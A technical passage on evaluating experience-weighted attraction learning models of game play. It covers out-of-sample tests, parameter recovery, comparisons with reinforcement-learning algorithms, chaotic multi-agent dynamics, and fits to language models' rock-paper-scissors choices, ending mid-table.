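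Reinforcement failed in the beauty contest because only the winner of a round earns anything, which leaves most players with nothing to reinforce, yet the numbers people chose fell quickly. The EWA and belief models credit forgone payoffs, so players in those models can learn from rounds they lose. Both models reproduced the fall, although they too underestimated its speed.

In price matching, people converged on the lowest price, 80, more sharply than belief learning predicts. Suppose the bonus is 50 and the other seller names 100. A seller who names 80 earns 130 but would have earned 149 by naming 99, so a belief learner moves towards 99. EWA subtracts the lowest possible payoff, 30, from both payoffs, then multiplies the result for the unchosen price by δ, here 0.63. This credits the price of 80 with 100 and the price of 99 with about 75, so 80 stays ahead.

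These cases support a δ between 0 and 1, but not any single value. Camerer and colleagues plotted estimates of δ, φ and κ from 20 data sets. The points were scattered across the cube of learning rules, and many of those from randomising games lay near average reinforcement. An analyst who applied the 1999 article's δ = 0.5 to a new game would have little reason to expect it to be right.

### Advice for a game outside the sample

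Camerer and colleagues tested whether the models transferred to new games. They estimated each model on six games and used it to give advice in the seventh, repeating this so that each game was left out once. In each round, the model forecast what the other players would do, given the play so far, and recommended the action with the highest expected payoff. The model's "economic value" is the percentage by which the recommended actions would have increased what players actually earned.

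The largest gains came in the beauty contest, where following self-tuning EWA would have raised players' earnings by 49.9%, full EWA by 40.8% and belief learning by 26.7%. Following reinforcement would have cost players 7.2%, because it underestimated how fast the others' numbers were falling. Most gains elsewhere were much smaller. In the median game, following the best model would have raised earnings by only 1.5%, partly because even perfect foresight would have added little there. In the patent race, reinforcement would have raised earnings the most, by 2.9%. In the pots game, following any of the learning models would have lowered earnings, while following quantal response would have raised them by 9.9%.

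Log likelihood penalises every poor forecast, including those that would not change what a player should do, whereas economic value counts only the mistakes that cost money. Economic value also compares the model with the players themselves, because a model can improve on their choices only if it predicts their opponents better than they do. In equilibrium, players already predict each other correctly, so no model could have positive value.

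The calculation holds the other players' later moves fixed, although following the advice might have changed them. Camerer and colleagues judged this "boomerang" effect to be small in most games. Ho, Camerer and Chong corrected for its effect on the player's future earnings in *The Economics of Learning Models* and still found that most models added value, with self-tuning EWA adding the most. The correction helps, but it relies on an estimate of how people would have responded to moves that nobody made.

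### Which errors each safeguard catches

Some readers of the self-tuning paper worried that Camerer and colleagues, who had tried various formulas on the seven games, might have settled on ones that happened to suit those games. Holding out 30% of the subjects does not guard against this, because the researchers could see how each version did on the held-out subjects before writing the next one. At conferences in 2001, the researchers therefore promised to analyse any data that people sent them by the end of the year.

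*Behavioural Game Theory* reports on one of three new data sets, a beauty contest played by individuals and by groups, with 80 choices to predict. Full EWA and belief learning tied for the best log likelihood at −279, and self-tuning EWA came third at −309. That gap is large for so few choices: the two leaders gave the chosen numbers a probability about 45% higher on average. The models finished in the same order in the original beauty contest, so there was no sign that the earlier scores were a fluke. But because the new data came from a type of game already in the sample, they could not show how well the formulas would predict play in an unfamiliar one. Camerer, Ho and Chong's *Functional EWA*, which covers self-tuning EWA under its earlier name, adds three games to the original seven. One of the two forms of EWA generally predicted best, and a type of reinforcement learning again did well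 in randomising games.

Together with the choice of what to hold out, these precautions cover different mistakes:

| Safeguard | Error it catches | Error that can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Hold out later rounds | Parameters fitted to accidents of the early rounds | Parameters that suit only these players |
| Hold out subjects | Parameters fitted to particular people | Parameters that suit only this game |
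| Hold out a whole game | Parameters that do not transfer to other games | Formulas chosen after looking at all the games |
| Penalise extra parameters | Better fit that comes from flexibility alone | A simple model that is wrong |
| Promise to analyse fresh data | Formulas tuned to familiar data, and selective reporting | Failures in types of game that nobody sends |

Under the Bayesian information criterion, a common way to penalise models for extra parameters, each extra parameter must raise the log likelihood by at least half the natural logarithm of the number of observations to justify its inclusion. With 1,000 choices that is about 3.5 points, so a model with three more parameters than its rival must fit better by more than 10 points. Camerer and colleagues say that they always penalise EWA when comparing its fit with that of simpler models.

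A penalty for extra parameters counts only the parameters that an analyst estimates. Self-tuning EWA has one, but its designers also chose formulas for φ, δ and κ, and each choice gave them room to fit the data without adding to the count. *Self-tuning experience weighted attraction learning in games* (2007) reports that the model predicts behaviour in new games as well as full EWA does, despite having fewer parameters. That is a good answer to the complaint that EWA has too many parameters, but only data that the designers had not seen when they wrote the formulas can test those formulas.

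### One round ahead or a whole match

In all these tests, the model forecast each round from what people had actually done in earlier rounds. Even if its forecast for round five was poor, it used the players' real moves from that round to forecast round six. In a simulation of a whole match, the model also has to generate the moves, so a mistake in round five becomes part of the history that the simulated players learn from and can affect every later round.

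A model can be good at predicting a player's next action from the actual record and bad at generating a realistic record of its own. Suppose an employee in the inspection game shirks in 80% of rounds, in long streaks. The employee switches to work after 5% of shirking rounds and to shirking after 20% of working rounds. In one model, the employee repeats the last action with a probability of 92%, whichever action it was. In another, the employee shirks with a probability of 80% in every round. Over 100 rounds, the first model has an expected log likelihood of −28, far better than the second model's −50. But the first model gives both switches the same probability, so the record it generates has shirking in only half the rounds, while the second model's record matches the actual 80%.

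The true model of this employee, with its two different switching rates, would do best on both tests. The conflict arises when the models being compared are each partly wrong, which is usual with human players.

Camerer and colleagues defend scoring on real histories. They say they have also simulated whole paths in several publications and drawn the same conclusions. They add that if an analyst compares how often players choose each action after each possible history, it doesn't matter whether the histories come from the data or from simulated paths that match the data. But an analyst who compares only overall frequencies may favor a model that misses how people respond to events, such as the 80% model, which predicts no streaks. Their argument is sound, but it doesn't address whether the model would produce realistic histories in the first place.

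In *Learning in experimental 2 × 2 games*, Chmura, Goerg and Selten (2012) ran both tests and got opposite rankings. Their data came from 864 people, who each played one of twelve two-action games for 200 rounds, with opponents randomly reassigned every round. In each game, the only equilibrium has both players randomising. Along with self-tuning EWA and a simple form of reinforcement, they tested two models of their own. In impulse-matching learning, a player feels a pull after each round towards the action that would have earned more. The pull is proportional to the difference in payoff, with losses counting double, and the player chooses each action with a probability proportional to the total pull towards it. In action-sampling learning, a player recalls a random handful of the opponent's past moves and picks the best reply to them.

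The quadratic score measured how well each model predicted players' choices from real histories. It is 1 when the model gave the player's choice a probability of one, 0.5 for a probability of one half, and −1 for a probability of zero. Self-tuning EWA had the best average, 0.637, and impulse matching came second. Only these two beat a forecast made from the overall frequency of each action in the experiment, so only they tracked changes over time well enough to improve on a fixed forecast. Self-tuning EWA was also the best model for 47% of the individual players, and impulse matching for 23%. Still, 0.637 is a modest score, about what a forecaster would get by always giving the chosen action a probability of 57%.

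Chmura and colleagues estimated λ on the same choices they used to score the model, so this was not a held-out test. Overfitting is unlikely to explain the result, because only one parameter was fitted to more than 170,000 choices. A version of self-tuning EWA with no estimated parameter scored nearly as well, at 0.624.

Chmura and colleagues then had populations of identical simulated players play one another for 200 rounds, 500 times per game, and compared their choice frequencies with those in the experiment. Their own two models fit the human data much better than the others did. The average squared distance from the data was 18 times as large for self-tuning EWA as for impulse matching. In one game, human row players chose "up" in 7.9% of rounds, while simulated EWA players chose it in 49.9%. The simulated EWA players' choice frequencies stayed close to a half in nearly every game, and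 estimating λ separately for each game barely helped. Chmura and colleagues suggest that the simulated players adjust to an inaccurate history and thereby create another one for everyone else.

Self-tuning EWA is thus a good choice for predicting the next move from a record of play. There is no such record for a game that nobody has played yet, and impulse matching would be much more reliable for predicting how a population will behave in new games of this kind. The economic-value test does not show how well the models predict without a record, because it too gave them the real history of the seventh game as play went on.

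### Recovering parameters from simulated players

Good predictions also do not show that the estimated parameters are correct. If two sets of parameters give nearly the same choice probabilities in a game, they will predict the choices of new subjects in that game about equally well. Analysts can check for this problem with parameter recovery. They simulate players with known parameters, estimate the parameters from the simulated choices using the usual method, and check whether the estimates match the known values.

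Salmon (2001), in *An Evaluation of Econometric Models of Adaptive Learning*, tested four methods for identifying people's learning rules on simulated data. All of them had difficulty telling which rule had generated the data. Camerer and colleagues nevertheless cite this paper, along with Cabrales and Garcia-Fontes (2000), as reassurance that if people really followed simple reinforcement or belief learning, the EWA estimates would generally reveal it, for many games and reasonable sample sizes. They conclude that when the estimates fall between these special cases, the intermediate values improve the fit.

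Their claim is narrower than Salmon's finding, and both could be true. Estimation might work when the player follows one of the pure rules in a suitable game and still fail in many other cases. But Salmon found that, overall, every method struggled, so success in some cases offers little general reassurance. Before inferring from intermediate estimates that a player is intermediate, an analyst has to check how well estimation recovers a player's true parameters in that particular game.

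James and Reagle (2013), in *Recoverability of Parameters from Learning Models*, looked for the cause of the difficulty in two bidding tasks. One was a sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid. In the other, a person names a price, and a random draw then determines whether they trade and on what terms. The simulated bidders followed EWA for 50 rounds. James and Reagle then compared each bidder's probabilities over all possible bids with those of a bidder with δ = φ = κ = 1, using a standard statistical test of whether two distributions differ. All the bidders in a comparison faced the same random draws.

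In the auction, the test could not distinguish a bidder with δ = 0, φ = 0.4 and κ = 0 from the reference bidder, although the two are far apart in both δ and φ. In the pricing procedure, with φ = 1, it could not distinguish reinforcement learning (δ = 0) from belief learning (δ = 1) when κ was 0.2 or higher. When κ was 1, it could not distinguish any of the tested combinations of δ and φ from one another.

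They also repeated the simulation 999 times with the same parameters and new random draws, to see how often the test would wrongly conclude that the parameters had changed. It should do so about 5% of the time. In the pricing procedure, it did so in nearly every run for most parameter values. In the auction, it was reliable for low and middling values, but when δ or φ was close to 1 it often wrongly found a change, because the random draws had shaped the bidders' behaviour more than their learning rule had.

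These results may overstate the problem for other settings. James and Reagle fixed λ at 1, studied two tasks with a lot of built-in chance, and examined the bidders' probabilities after round 50 without using the rounds that led to them. An analyst with the full sequence of choices might learn more. But James and Reagle had the exact probability of every bid, while an analyst of real players sees only one bid per round.

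Two sets of parameters that predict similar play in one game may predict different play in another, so data from a second game can help tell them apart when more data from the first cannot. For the same reason, accurate predictions in a game that was not used to fit the model are better evidence for the parameters than accurate predictions for subjects who were left out of the fitting. To make δ easier to estimate, an analyst can also simulate players with low and high δ in advance and choose payoffs that lead them to behave differently.

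### Differences between players

The usual estimates also assume that everyone in an experiment learns the same way. Camerer and colleagues cite Wilcox's 2003 finding that when players differ in all their parameters, the estimate of δ is too low in games where the equilibrium is random. They accept that this bias may explain why low values of δ so often fit those games well.

Differences between people can look like learning. Suppose that half the employees in an experiment shirk in 80% of rounds, the other half shirk in 20%, and nobody learns. An employee who has just shirked has an 80% chance of belonging to the first group, so the chance of shirking again is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%. An analyst who treats everyone as the same person sees that people tend to repeat what they have just done, whatever the alternative would have paid. EWA can reproduce that pattern with a low δ, which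 strengthens chosen actions more than unchosen ones.

This kind of error doesn't necessarily spoil predictions for new subjects from the same mixture of people. It matters when someone treats δ as a fact about how people think or applies it to a different group. It may also have affected self-tuning EWA, whose formula for δ gives lower values in games that call for randomising, in line with earlier estimates.

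*Experience-Weighted Attraction Learning in Coordination Games* (Camerer and Ho, 1998) allowed for two groups of players with different parameters, whereas Camerer and Ho's earlier work had assumed one representative player. Self-tuning EWA goes further in one respect, since it gives players different values of φ and δ when they have had different experiences. Two players with the same experience still get the same values, so it cannot represent people who learn differently from the same experience.

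### What players know and believe

Some models have predicted better than EWA because they used information that it leaves out or handled missing information differently. In *Experience-weighted attraction learning in sender-receiver signaling games*, Anderson and Camerer (2000) studied games in which one player has private information and sends a message, and the other responds. The sender never sees how the receiver would have responded to a different message, so the payoff from that message is a guess. EWA was quite good at predicting how fast players switched strategies, but a group of models that Anderson and Camerer call "unchosen message" models did slightly better.

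In *Comparing Learning Models With Ideal Micro Experimental Data Sets*, Nyarko and Schotter had people play a two-action constant-sum game for 60 rounds, some against a fixed opponent and some against a new one each round. Before each choice, the players forecast their opponent's move and were paid for accuracy. A model based on these stated beliefs predicted each player's choices better than both EWA and reinforcement did.

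The comparison favored the stated-beliefs model, which received new information from the player in every round, whereas EWA had only the history and the payoffs. Someone trying to predict a player's moves will not normally have round-by-round reports of what that player expects. Still, the result shows that players' expectations contained useful information that EWA's summary of past payoffs missed. It also makes it more plausible that people forecast their opponents' moves, which their choices alone cannot establish.

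Asking players to predict what their opponent will do may change how they play. Camerer and colleagues describe an experiment in which one player could take a safe 60 or choose a riskier action that paid 80 if the other player chose left and 10 otherwise. The riskier action was the better choice because the other player always earned more by choosing left. Without being asked for a prediction, 70% of people took the safe 60. When the experimenters first asked them to predict the other player's choice, 70% chose the riskier action. Nyarko and Schotter's players, who stated a prediction in every round, may therefore have relied on beliefs more than people do when they aren't asked for predictions.

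Camerer and colleagues are generally wary of a model that does well in a single experiment it was designed for, and they point to the dozens of data sets to which EWA has been applied. This objection has some force against results from one constant-sum game, but less against those of Chmura and colleagues, who used twelve games and many more players, although all twelve games had the same basic structure.

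Experimenters have also gathered evidence less intrusively by hiding the payoffs in boxes on a computer screen and recording which ones a player opens with the mouse, in what order and for how long. In experiments that Camerer and colleagues review, these records helped researchers predict what people chose and answer some questions that the choices left open. A player who never opens the box for the action they didn't choose cannot be weighing its exact payoff, whatever value of δ fits their choices.

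## How the rule compares with the algorithms that train AI agents

Researchers have to infer human players' learning rule from what they choose and what they look at. They can often read the rule for an AI agent in its training code, and algebra is then enough to show how closely EWA matches it. The comparison is simplest in the setting EWA assumes, where the same game repeats and only what the players have learned carries over between rounds.

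### Hedge

Hedge, or multiplicative weights, keeps a score S for each action and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which is machine learning's name for the logit rule. Here is its update next to that of EWA with δ = 1, φ = 1 and κ = 1:

Hedge: S_j(t) = S_j(t−1) + η·π_j(t), with P_j proportional to e^(S_j)

EWA: A_j(t) = A_j(t−1) + π_j(t), with P_j proportional to e^(λ·A_j)

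If the step size η equals λ and neither player starts with a preference, the two give the same probabilities in every round.

Hedge guarantees that a player's average regret per round shrinks to zero whatever the other players do, provided the step sizes are suitable (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019, *Neural Replicator Dynamics*). Regret is the gap between what the player earned and what the best single action would have earned over the same rounds. The step sizes typically shrink in proportion to 1/√t. EWA's λ stays fixed, so the guarantee does not automatically apply to an EWA player with these parameters.

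A low-regret algorithm can also adapt slowly. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one of them, the matcher, wins a point if the coins match and loses a point if they differ. Suppose the matcher uses Hedge and the opponent shows heads for 40 rounds, then tails for 60. After 40 rounds, heads leads tails by 80 points in Hedge's totals. The lead then shrinks by only 2 points a round, so the matcher keeps showing heads for another 40 rounds. If choices follow the scores closely, Hedge earns about 18 points in total, close to the 20 that always showing tails would have earned. With φ = 0.9, the lead for heads reaches just under 20 and disappears within seven rounds of the opponent's switch, and the matcher earns about 85 points.

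### Q-learning

Q-learning estimates the value of each action. In a game with only one situation, it moves the chosen action's estimate a fraction η of the way towards the reward received and leaves the other estimates alone. Average reinforcement, the EWA rule with δ = 0 and κ = 0, is almost the same once the experience weight has settled:

| | Chosen action | Every other action |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | (1−η)·Q_j + η·π_j | Q_j |
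| Average reinforcement | φ·A_j + (1−φ)·π_j | φ·A_j |

With φ = 1−η, the two rules update the chosen action identically but treat unchosen actions differently. Suppose an action with a score of 3 goes unchosen for ten rounds while the alternative has a steady score of 2. A Q-learner keeps the score at 3 and, with λ = 1, still chooses the action with probability 0.73. For an EWA player with φ = 0.9 and the same λ, the score decays to 1.05 and the probability falls to 0.28. When payoffs are negative, a score of −3 rises towards zero, so the EWA player becomes more likely to return to an action it had good reason to avoid.

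Nicole and Sollich (2017), in *Dynamical selection of Nash equilibria using Experience Weighted Attraction Learning*, put average reinforcement and one-state Q-learning in one equation, with a parameter for how fast the attractions of unchosen actions decay. The parameter is 1 for average reinforcement and 0 for Q-learning. An analyst fitting EWA to a Q-learner could estimate this parameter too. The paper's simulations also show that identical learners can come to behave differently. When the parameter was 1 and λ was high enough, traders with the same probability of buying split into groups that favoured different markets.

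Some papers use the name "Q-learning" for a different rule. In *Convergence and Connectivity*, Leonte, Hussain and colleagues (2025) study "Q-learning dynamics" in which every action's value moves each round towards its expected reward against the other players' current strategies. This is EWA with δ = 1 and κ = 0, also known as weighted fictitious play. A convergence proof for this rule does not automatically cover an agent that learns only from the rewards it receives.

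### Policy gradient

Policy gradient methods change the policy directly, in whatever direction most increases expected reward. If π̄ is the player's average payoff under its current probabilities, then π̄ = Σ_k P_k·π_k. Raising the score S_j raises P_j at the rate P_j(1−P_j) and lowers every other P_k at the rate P_j·P_k. Adding up the effects on π̄ gives P_j·(π_j − π̄), a result that *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also derives. The update is therefore

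S_j(t) = S_j(t−1) + η·P_j(t)·[π_j(t) − π̄(t)]

No EWA parameters reproduce policy gradient, because EWA gives forgone payoffs a fixed weight δ, while policy gradient's weight depends on how often the player already chooses the action. The closest EWA rule is cumulative reinforcement with φ = 1, which on average raises an action's attraction by P_j·π_j per round. Policy gradient instead measures payoffs relative to the player's current average, so adding ten points to every payoff does not affect its updates. The same addition can change an EWA player's choices whenever δ is below 1.

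The factor P_j makes rare actions slow to recover. Suppose that in matching pennies the player shows tails 1% of the time when the opponent switches to tails. Each round, Hedge closes the gap between the two scores by 2η and policy gradient closes it by about 0.04η, a fiftieth as much. If the player had been showing tails half the time, policy gradient would have closed the gap half as fast as Hedge.

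Hennes and colleagues measured the effect on regret by having the opponent switch from heads to tails 40% of the way through games of different lengths. They told the player the payoff of every action, including those it didn't choose. Even when they tuned the step size to each length, policy gradient's regret grew roughly with the square root of the number of rounds. When they added a third action that always loses, policy gradient's regret grew in direct proportion to the number of rounds, while Hedge's stayed constant. Their remedy, Neural Replicator Dynamics, is a one-line change to policy gradient that removes the factor P_j. In a game with one situation and full information about payoffs, this change turns policy gradient into Hedge. The method can also train neural networks, and in small card games it adapted faster than policy gradient when the rewards changed.

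### Where the comparison ends

Most trained agents face many situations, and an action now can affect rewards much later. In *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (2026), Geng, Chen and colleagues analyse actor–critic learning, in which one component (the critic) estimates the value of each action in each state of the environment and another (the actor) adjusts the policy. After each step, the critic moves its estimate for the action taken towards

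reward + γ × estimated value of the next state

where γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts.

Plain EWA has no such term, so it could not represent the borrower who repays to keep getting loans. If the lending game never ends and lenders refuse anyone who has ever defaulted, always repaying is worth 60/(1−γ) and defaulting at once is worth 150 + 10γ/(1−γ). Repaying is better when γ is above about 0.64. An actor–critic agent could learn this if its state included whether it had defaulted.

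Agents that use neural networks differ even more from EWA. An EWA player updates each attraction separately, but a network uses the same weights in many situations, so a reward in one can change its behaviour in others. Many agents also store past experience and train on it repeatedly, whereas in EWA each round updates the attractions once and its influence then fades. Once a developer freezes the policy, rewards no longer change its weights, although the agent may still adapt to the history in its context.

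| Agent | Closest EWA parameters | How well EWA describes it |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge with a fixed step size | δ = 1, φ = 1, κ = 1 | Exactly |
| All-actions "Q-learning" of Leonte and colleagues | δ = 1, κ = 0 | Exactly, with expected payoffs and a settled experience weight |
| One-state Q-learning from received rewards | δ = 0, κ = 0 | Approximately; neglected actions differ |
| One-state policy gradient | δ = 0, φ = 1, κ = 1 | Loosely; the sizes of the updates differ |
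| Neural network trained over many states | None | Only by analogy |
| Frozen policy that ignores the history of play | None | Not as a learner; its rule stays the same |
| Language model adapting in context | Estimated from its choices | Possibly as a summary of behaviour, which only data can settle |

### Two learners with two actions

When both players learn, each changes the problem the other faces. Their strategies may settle at a fixed point, repeat in a cycle or become chaotic. Chaotic strategies never repeat, and tiny differences in the starting point grow exponentially.

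Pangallo and colleagues derived the conditions for each outcome in two-action games. They assumed δ = 1 and let players observe enough moves between updates to know each other's probabilities. In games like the inspection game, the outcome depends on how strongly each player's best action depends on what the other does. In the inspection game, their measure of this is 1 for the employee and −0.5 for the employer, and the equilibrium is stable if

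λ·√(1 × 0.5) ≤ √(1−φ²)

for players who sum payoffs. For players who average them, λ(1−φ) replaces λ. This gives the following highest values of λ at which play still settles:

| φ | Summing (κ = 1) | Averaging (κ = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| 0.9 | 0.62 | 6.2 |
| 0.99 | 0.20 | 20 |

Longer memory seems to destabilise players who sum past payoffs and stabilise those who average them. Because of the difference in scale noted earlier, a summing player's scores grow as memory lengthens, so the same λ makes the player favour the highest-scoring action more strongly. Anyone assessing a claim that long memory causes chaos therefore needs to check whether the players sum or average.

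Above the threshold, play cycles or becomes chaotic. In one asymmetric game, with φ = 0.3 and summed payoffs, Pangallo and colleagues found that play settled when λ was below 0.5 and alternated between cycles and chaos when λ was above about 0.8. When they made players update after every move, the extra randomness blurred these patterns without removing them.

Random sampling can also produce cycles by itself. In *Cycles of cooperation and defection in imperfect learning*, Galla (2011) had players choose among three strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma: always cooperate, always defect, and tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move. With perfect memory, they ended up always defecting. With moderate forgetting, a mixture of strategies with a lot of cooperation could also become stable. When the players updated after small samples of each other's moves, sampling errors kept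 pushing them away from this mixture, and they swung back and forth between cooperation and defection, with swings half as large when the sample was four times as large.

### Games with many actions

Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, generated random two-player games in which each player had 50 actions and learned by EWA with δ = 1 and κ = 1. The outcome depended largely on the correlation Γ between the players' payoffs and on the ratio (1−φ)/λ. The correlation ranges from −1 in a zero-sum game to 1 when both players always receive the same payoff. The ratio is high when players forget quickly or respond weakly to their scores.

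Combined with the results for two actions, and with those of Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, the regions look roughly like this:

| Game | High (1−φ)/λ | Low (1−φ)/λ |
|---|---|---|
| Two actions, strong dominance | One fixed point, with choices near random | One fixed point, near the equilibrium |
| Two actions, coordination | One fixed point, with choices near random | Usually several fixed points; the start decides |
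| Two actions, no stable pair | One fixed point, with choices near random | Cycles or low-dimensional chaos |
| Many actions, Γ above 0 | One fixed point | Many fixed points |
| Many actions, Γ below 0 | One fixed point | Mostly chaos, with cycles near the boundaries |

In the third row, averaging players always return to convergence if their updates are small enough. In the games with many actions, small updates do not always restore convergence, because the boundary then depends only on Γ and the ratio (1−φ)/λ. The exception is a two-player zero-sum game (Γ = −1), where chaos appears only as the ratio approaches zero.

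Galla and Farmer calculate a ratio of about 0.03 from pooled human data and suggest that real learning may operate in or near the chaotic region. This evidence is weak because the ratio varied a lot between experiments, the experiments used games with few actions, and the estimates of δ and κ often differed from the values in the model. The ratio also depends on the units of payoff, so an experiment can be placed on their diagram only after its payoffs are rescaled to match the model's.

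Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer (2018), in *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games*, looked for a feature of the payoff table that predicts failure to converge. They let players take turns giving the best reply to each other's last move. In the inspection game, these replies cycle forever. Other games also have fixed points, where neither player would change action. The predicted failure rate is the number of actions per player in cycles, divided by the sum of that number and the number of fixed points. A game with one two-action cycle and one fixed point has a predicted failure rate of 2/3.

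They tested this measure on 1,000 random games with 20 actions, using six learning rules that included two forms of EWA. For every rule, it explained more than 75% of the variation in failure rates between groups of games with the same pattern of cycles and fixed points. It is less reliable for a single game. It predicts a failure rate of 100% for the inspection game, but averaging EWA players with φ = 0.9 and λ = 1 settle when they play it. Cycles are also very common in competitive games. Only 2.7% of random games with 10 actions and a payoff correlation of −0.7 have none.

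Real games are not drawn at random, however, and some have a structure that rules out cycles. *Experience-weighted attraction learning in network coordination games* (Guo, 2023) proves that a version of EWA generally settles when players on a network gain from matching their neighbours, including when δ is below 1. By contrast, *Unpredictable dynamics in congestion games* (Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues, 2022) proves that chaos can occur when a large population of EWA learners chooses between just two resources that get worse as more people use them, although forgetting can prevent it.

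### Many players, and agents closer to practice

Adding players makes convergence rarer. Sanders and colleagues calculate that the region with a single stable fixed point shrinks towards nothing as the number of players grows, and with three or more players, even zero-sum games have a substantial chaotic region.

Leonte and colleagues dropped the assumption that every agent's payoff depends on every other agent. They placed agents on random networks, where each interacts only with its neighbours, and showed that the number of neighbours affects whether play settles more than the total number of agents does. The exploration rate is 1/λ, so a low rate means that agents choose the action with the highest attraction more consistently. In one of their games, with each pair connected with a probability of 5%, play settled at exploration rates below 2 even with more than 150 agents. With a connection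 probability of 75%, it could fail to settle with as few as 25 agents. More exploration restores convergence, but play then converges to a point further from the Nash equilibrium. These results are for the all-actions rule, in games without changing states.

Geng and colleagues extended the analysis to actor–critic agents in games with several states. They assumed that the critic learns much faster than the policy changes, and gave the agents a bonus for keeping their choices varied. If z is the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of two actions, it changes at the rate

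(difference in the actions' estimated values) − η·z

where η is now the strength of the bonus. The second term makes old preferences fade, as φ does in EWA. With a single state and γ = 0, this is the slow-learning limit of the EWA rule that Galla and Farmer studied. EWA can thus be a good guide to an actor–critic agent in this special case, although the agent's code looks quite different. (Their actor multiplies probabilities as Hedge does, so it avoids the extra factor P_j of plain policy gradient.)

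Without the bonus, these agents can never be drawn to an equilibrium in which they randomise. In a two-state version of matching pennies, their play went from regular cycles to chaos as γ rose, but adding a bonus made it converge. In a prisoner's dilemma where defection damages the environment, a moderate bonus led agents that gave enough weight to future rewards to cooperate from any starting point.

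Another way to stop the cycling is to vary the speed of learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a variant of Q-learning that shifts its policy towards the action with the highest estimated value, quickly when the agent is doing worse than its past average and slowly when it is doing better. An idealised version based on gradient ascent provably reaches equilibrium in every two-player, two-action game. EWA cannot represent this rule because its parameters do not depend on how well the player is doing. Self-tuning EWA does vary φ, but in response to changes in how the other players behave.

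However, convergence does not guarantee a good outcome. *Finite-Sample Convergence in Networked Average Reward MARL* (2026) constructs a cooperative task for two agents in which one pair of choices is strictly better for both. Policy gradient agents that start close enough to the worse pair still converge to it.

In two-player zero-sum games, Hedge's average policy over time approaches equilibrium even while its current policy keeps cycling. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) points out that in such cases a developer should use the averaged policy, since the final saved version of the agent could come from any point in the cycle.

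### What chaos means for prediction

In the chaotic region, an analyst with exactly the right parameters still cannot predict play far ahead. If errors doubled every five rounds, for example, an error of 0.001 in the analyst's estimate of a starting probability would grow to 0.1 in about 33 rounds. Measuring the starting point a thousand times more accurately would delay this by only about 50 rounds. Small errors in φ or λ have a similar effect because they make the forecast slightly wrong in every round.

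Forecasts one round ahead don't have this problem, so a model of chaotic learners could do well on the held-out tests described earlier and still fail to predict round 200 from round 1.

Galla and Farmer distinguish between simple and complicated chaos. If the strategies move along a cycle or a low-dimensional path, an observer can predict play by finding similar moments in the past and seeing what happened next. In their 50-action games, the paths often had so many dimensions that no realistic amount of data would contain a close enough match. They conjecture that some games are unlearnable by any method that relies on past play alone. An analyst who knew the learning rule and the current attractions would still predict the next few rounds better than such an observer.

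Some statistical features of play may remain predictable even when the exact moves are not. Pangallo and colleagues predict that in games like matching pennies, the moves of players who keep cycling will stay correlated over many rounds, while those of players who have settled will look like independent coin tosses. An analyst can test this prediction on the record of a long match between two AI agents without estimating any parameters.

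## What happens when the model is fitted to language models

A language model's weights stay fixed during a match, so its training code contains no rule for how its play changes from round to round. Researchers have to estimate such a rule from the model's choices, as they do with people. Two studies from 2026 fitted a form of EWA to such choices, and in both, other models predicted the choices better than EWA did.

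### Rock-paper-scissors against fifteen bots

Wang and colleagues compared four language models with 411 people who had played rock-paper-scissors in an earlier experiment. Each game lasted 300 rounds, with 3 points for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss. The opponent was one of 15 simple bots. Seven followed a rule, such as playing whatever beats their own previous move, in 90% of rounds. The other eight used patterns in the player's moves to predict the next one and counter it. Each language model played every bot 20 times, making 90,000 choices. The people made 129,087 in total.

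Plain EWA is badly suited to these bots. The bot that plays whatever beats its own last move goes from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, so it plays each move about a third of the time. All three replies therefore earn about the same on average, and an EWA player with a long memory has little reason to prefer one. Yet a player who looks at the bot's last move can predict its next one 90% of the time.

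Wang and colleagues therefore built a variant, contextual sophisticated EWA, that keeps separate attractions for each history of the last two rounds. A round has nine possible joint moves, so there are 81 histories, each with its own three attractions and experience weight. After each round, the variant updates only the attractions for the history that preceded it. It can learn that scissors wins in the round after the bot plays rock, and that rock wins in the round after the bot plays paper.

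The variant also keeps a second set of attractions for the opponent, based on the opponent's payoffs, and uses it to forecast the opponent's next move, as sophisticated EWA does. It has ten parameters: φ, δ, ρ and λ for each set of attractions, and two weights that control how the forecast affects the model's choice.

Wang and colleagues fitted the EWA variant separately to four language models and to people. For each group, they estimated the parameters on half of the evaluation games and scored the model on the other half, then swapped the halves. The variant scored better than the equilibrium prediction, which gives each move a probability of one third, in all five groups. This is easy to achieve, since any model that accounts for a player repeating moves will do so. But the variant scored worse in every group than programs the researchers had found by automated search (p < 0.001).

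The search used AlphaEvolve, which has a language model, here Gemini 2.5 Flash, repeatedly rewrite a program and keeps the best versions. Wang and colleagues selected programs for accuracy and simplicity and allowed each one ten parameters, as many as the EWA variant has. Extra parameters therefore don't explain why the programs predicted better than the EWA variant, although the search could try many structures and the variant had only one. The programs also predicted at least as well as a recurrent neural network, a flexible model that can fit almost any pattern in a sequence. The researchers ran every method three times and reported the run with the best score on the evaluation games, which slightly inflates the results for all methods.

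Because Wang and colleagues did not test plain EWA, the result doesn't show which part of the variant failed. Two features look like handicaps. If a player visited all 81 histories equally often, each would come up fewer than four times in a game, so many attractions rest on very little evidence. The forecast also suits most of the rule-following bots poorly, because it assumes that the opponent learns from payoffs. Once a language model has worked out the rock-paper-scissors cycle and keeps winning, the forecast gives the bot's losing moves an ever lower probability, even though the bot keeps making them. The fitted weights can limit the damage by giving the forecast little influence. The variant also lost on the human data, so its defeat isn't evidence of anything peculiar to AI.

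### What the better programs share with EWA

Many of the programs predicted almost equally well. For each group, Wang and colleagues examined the simplest program that scored within 0.005 of the best.

| Program for | Keeps a score for each action | Updates unchosen actions | Counts the opponent's moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | After each joint move | No | Overall |
| GPT OSS 120B | Overall | Yes | Overall |
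| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro | After each joint move | Yes | After each of its moves |
| GPT-5.1 | After each joint move | Yes | After each pair of its moves |

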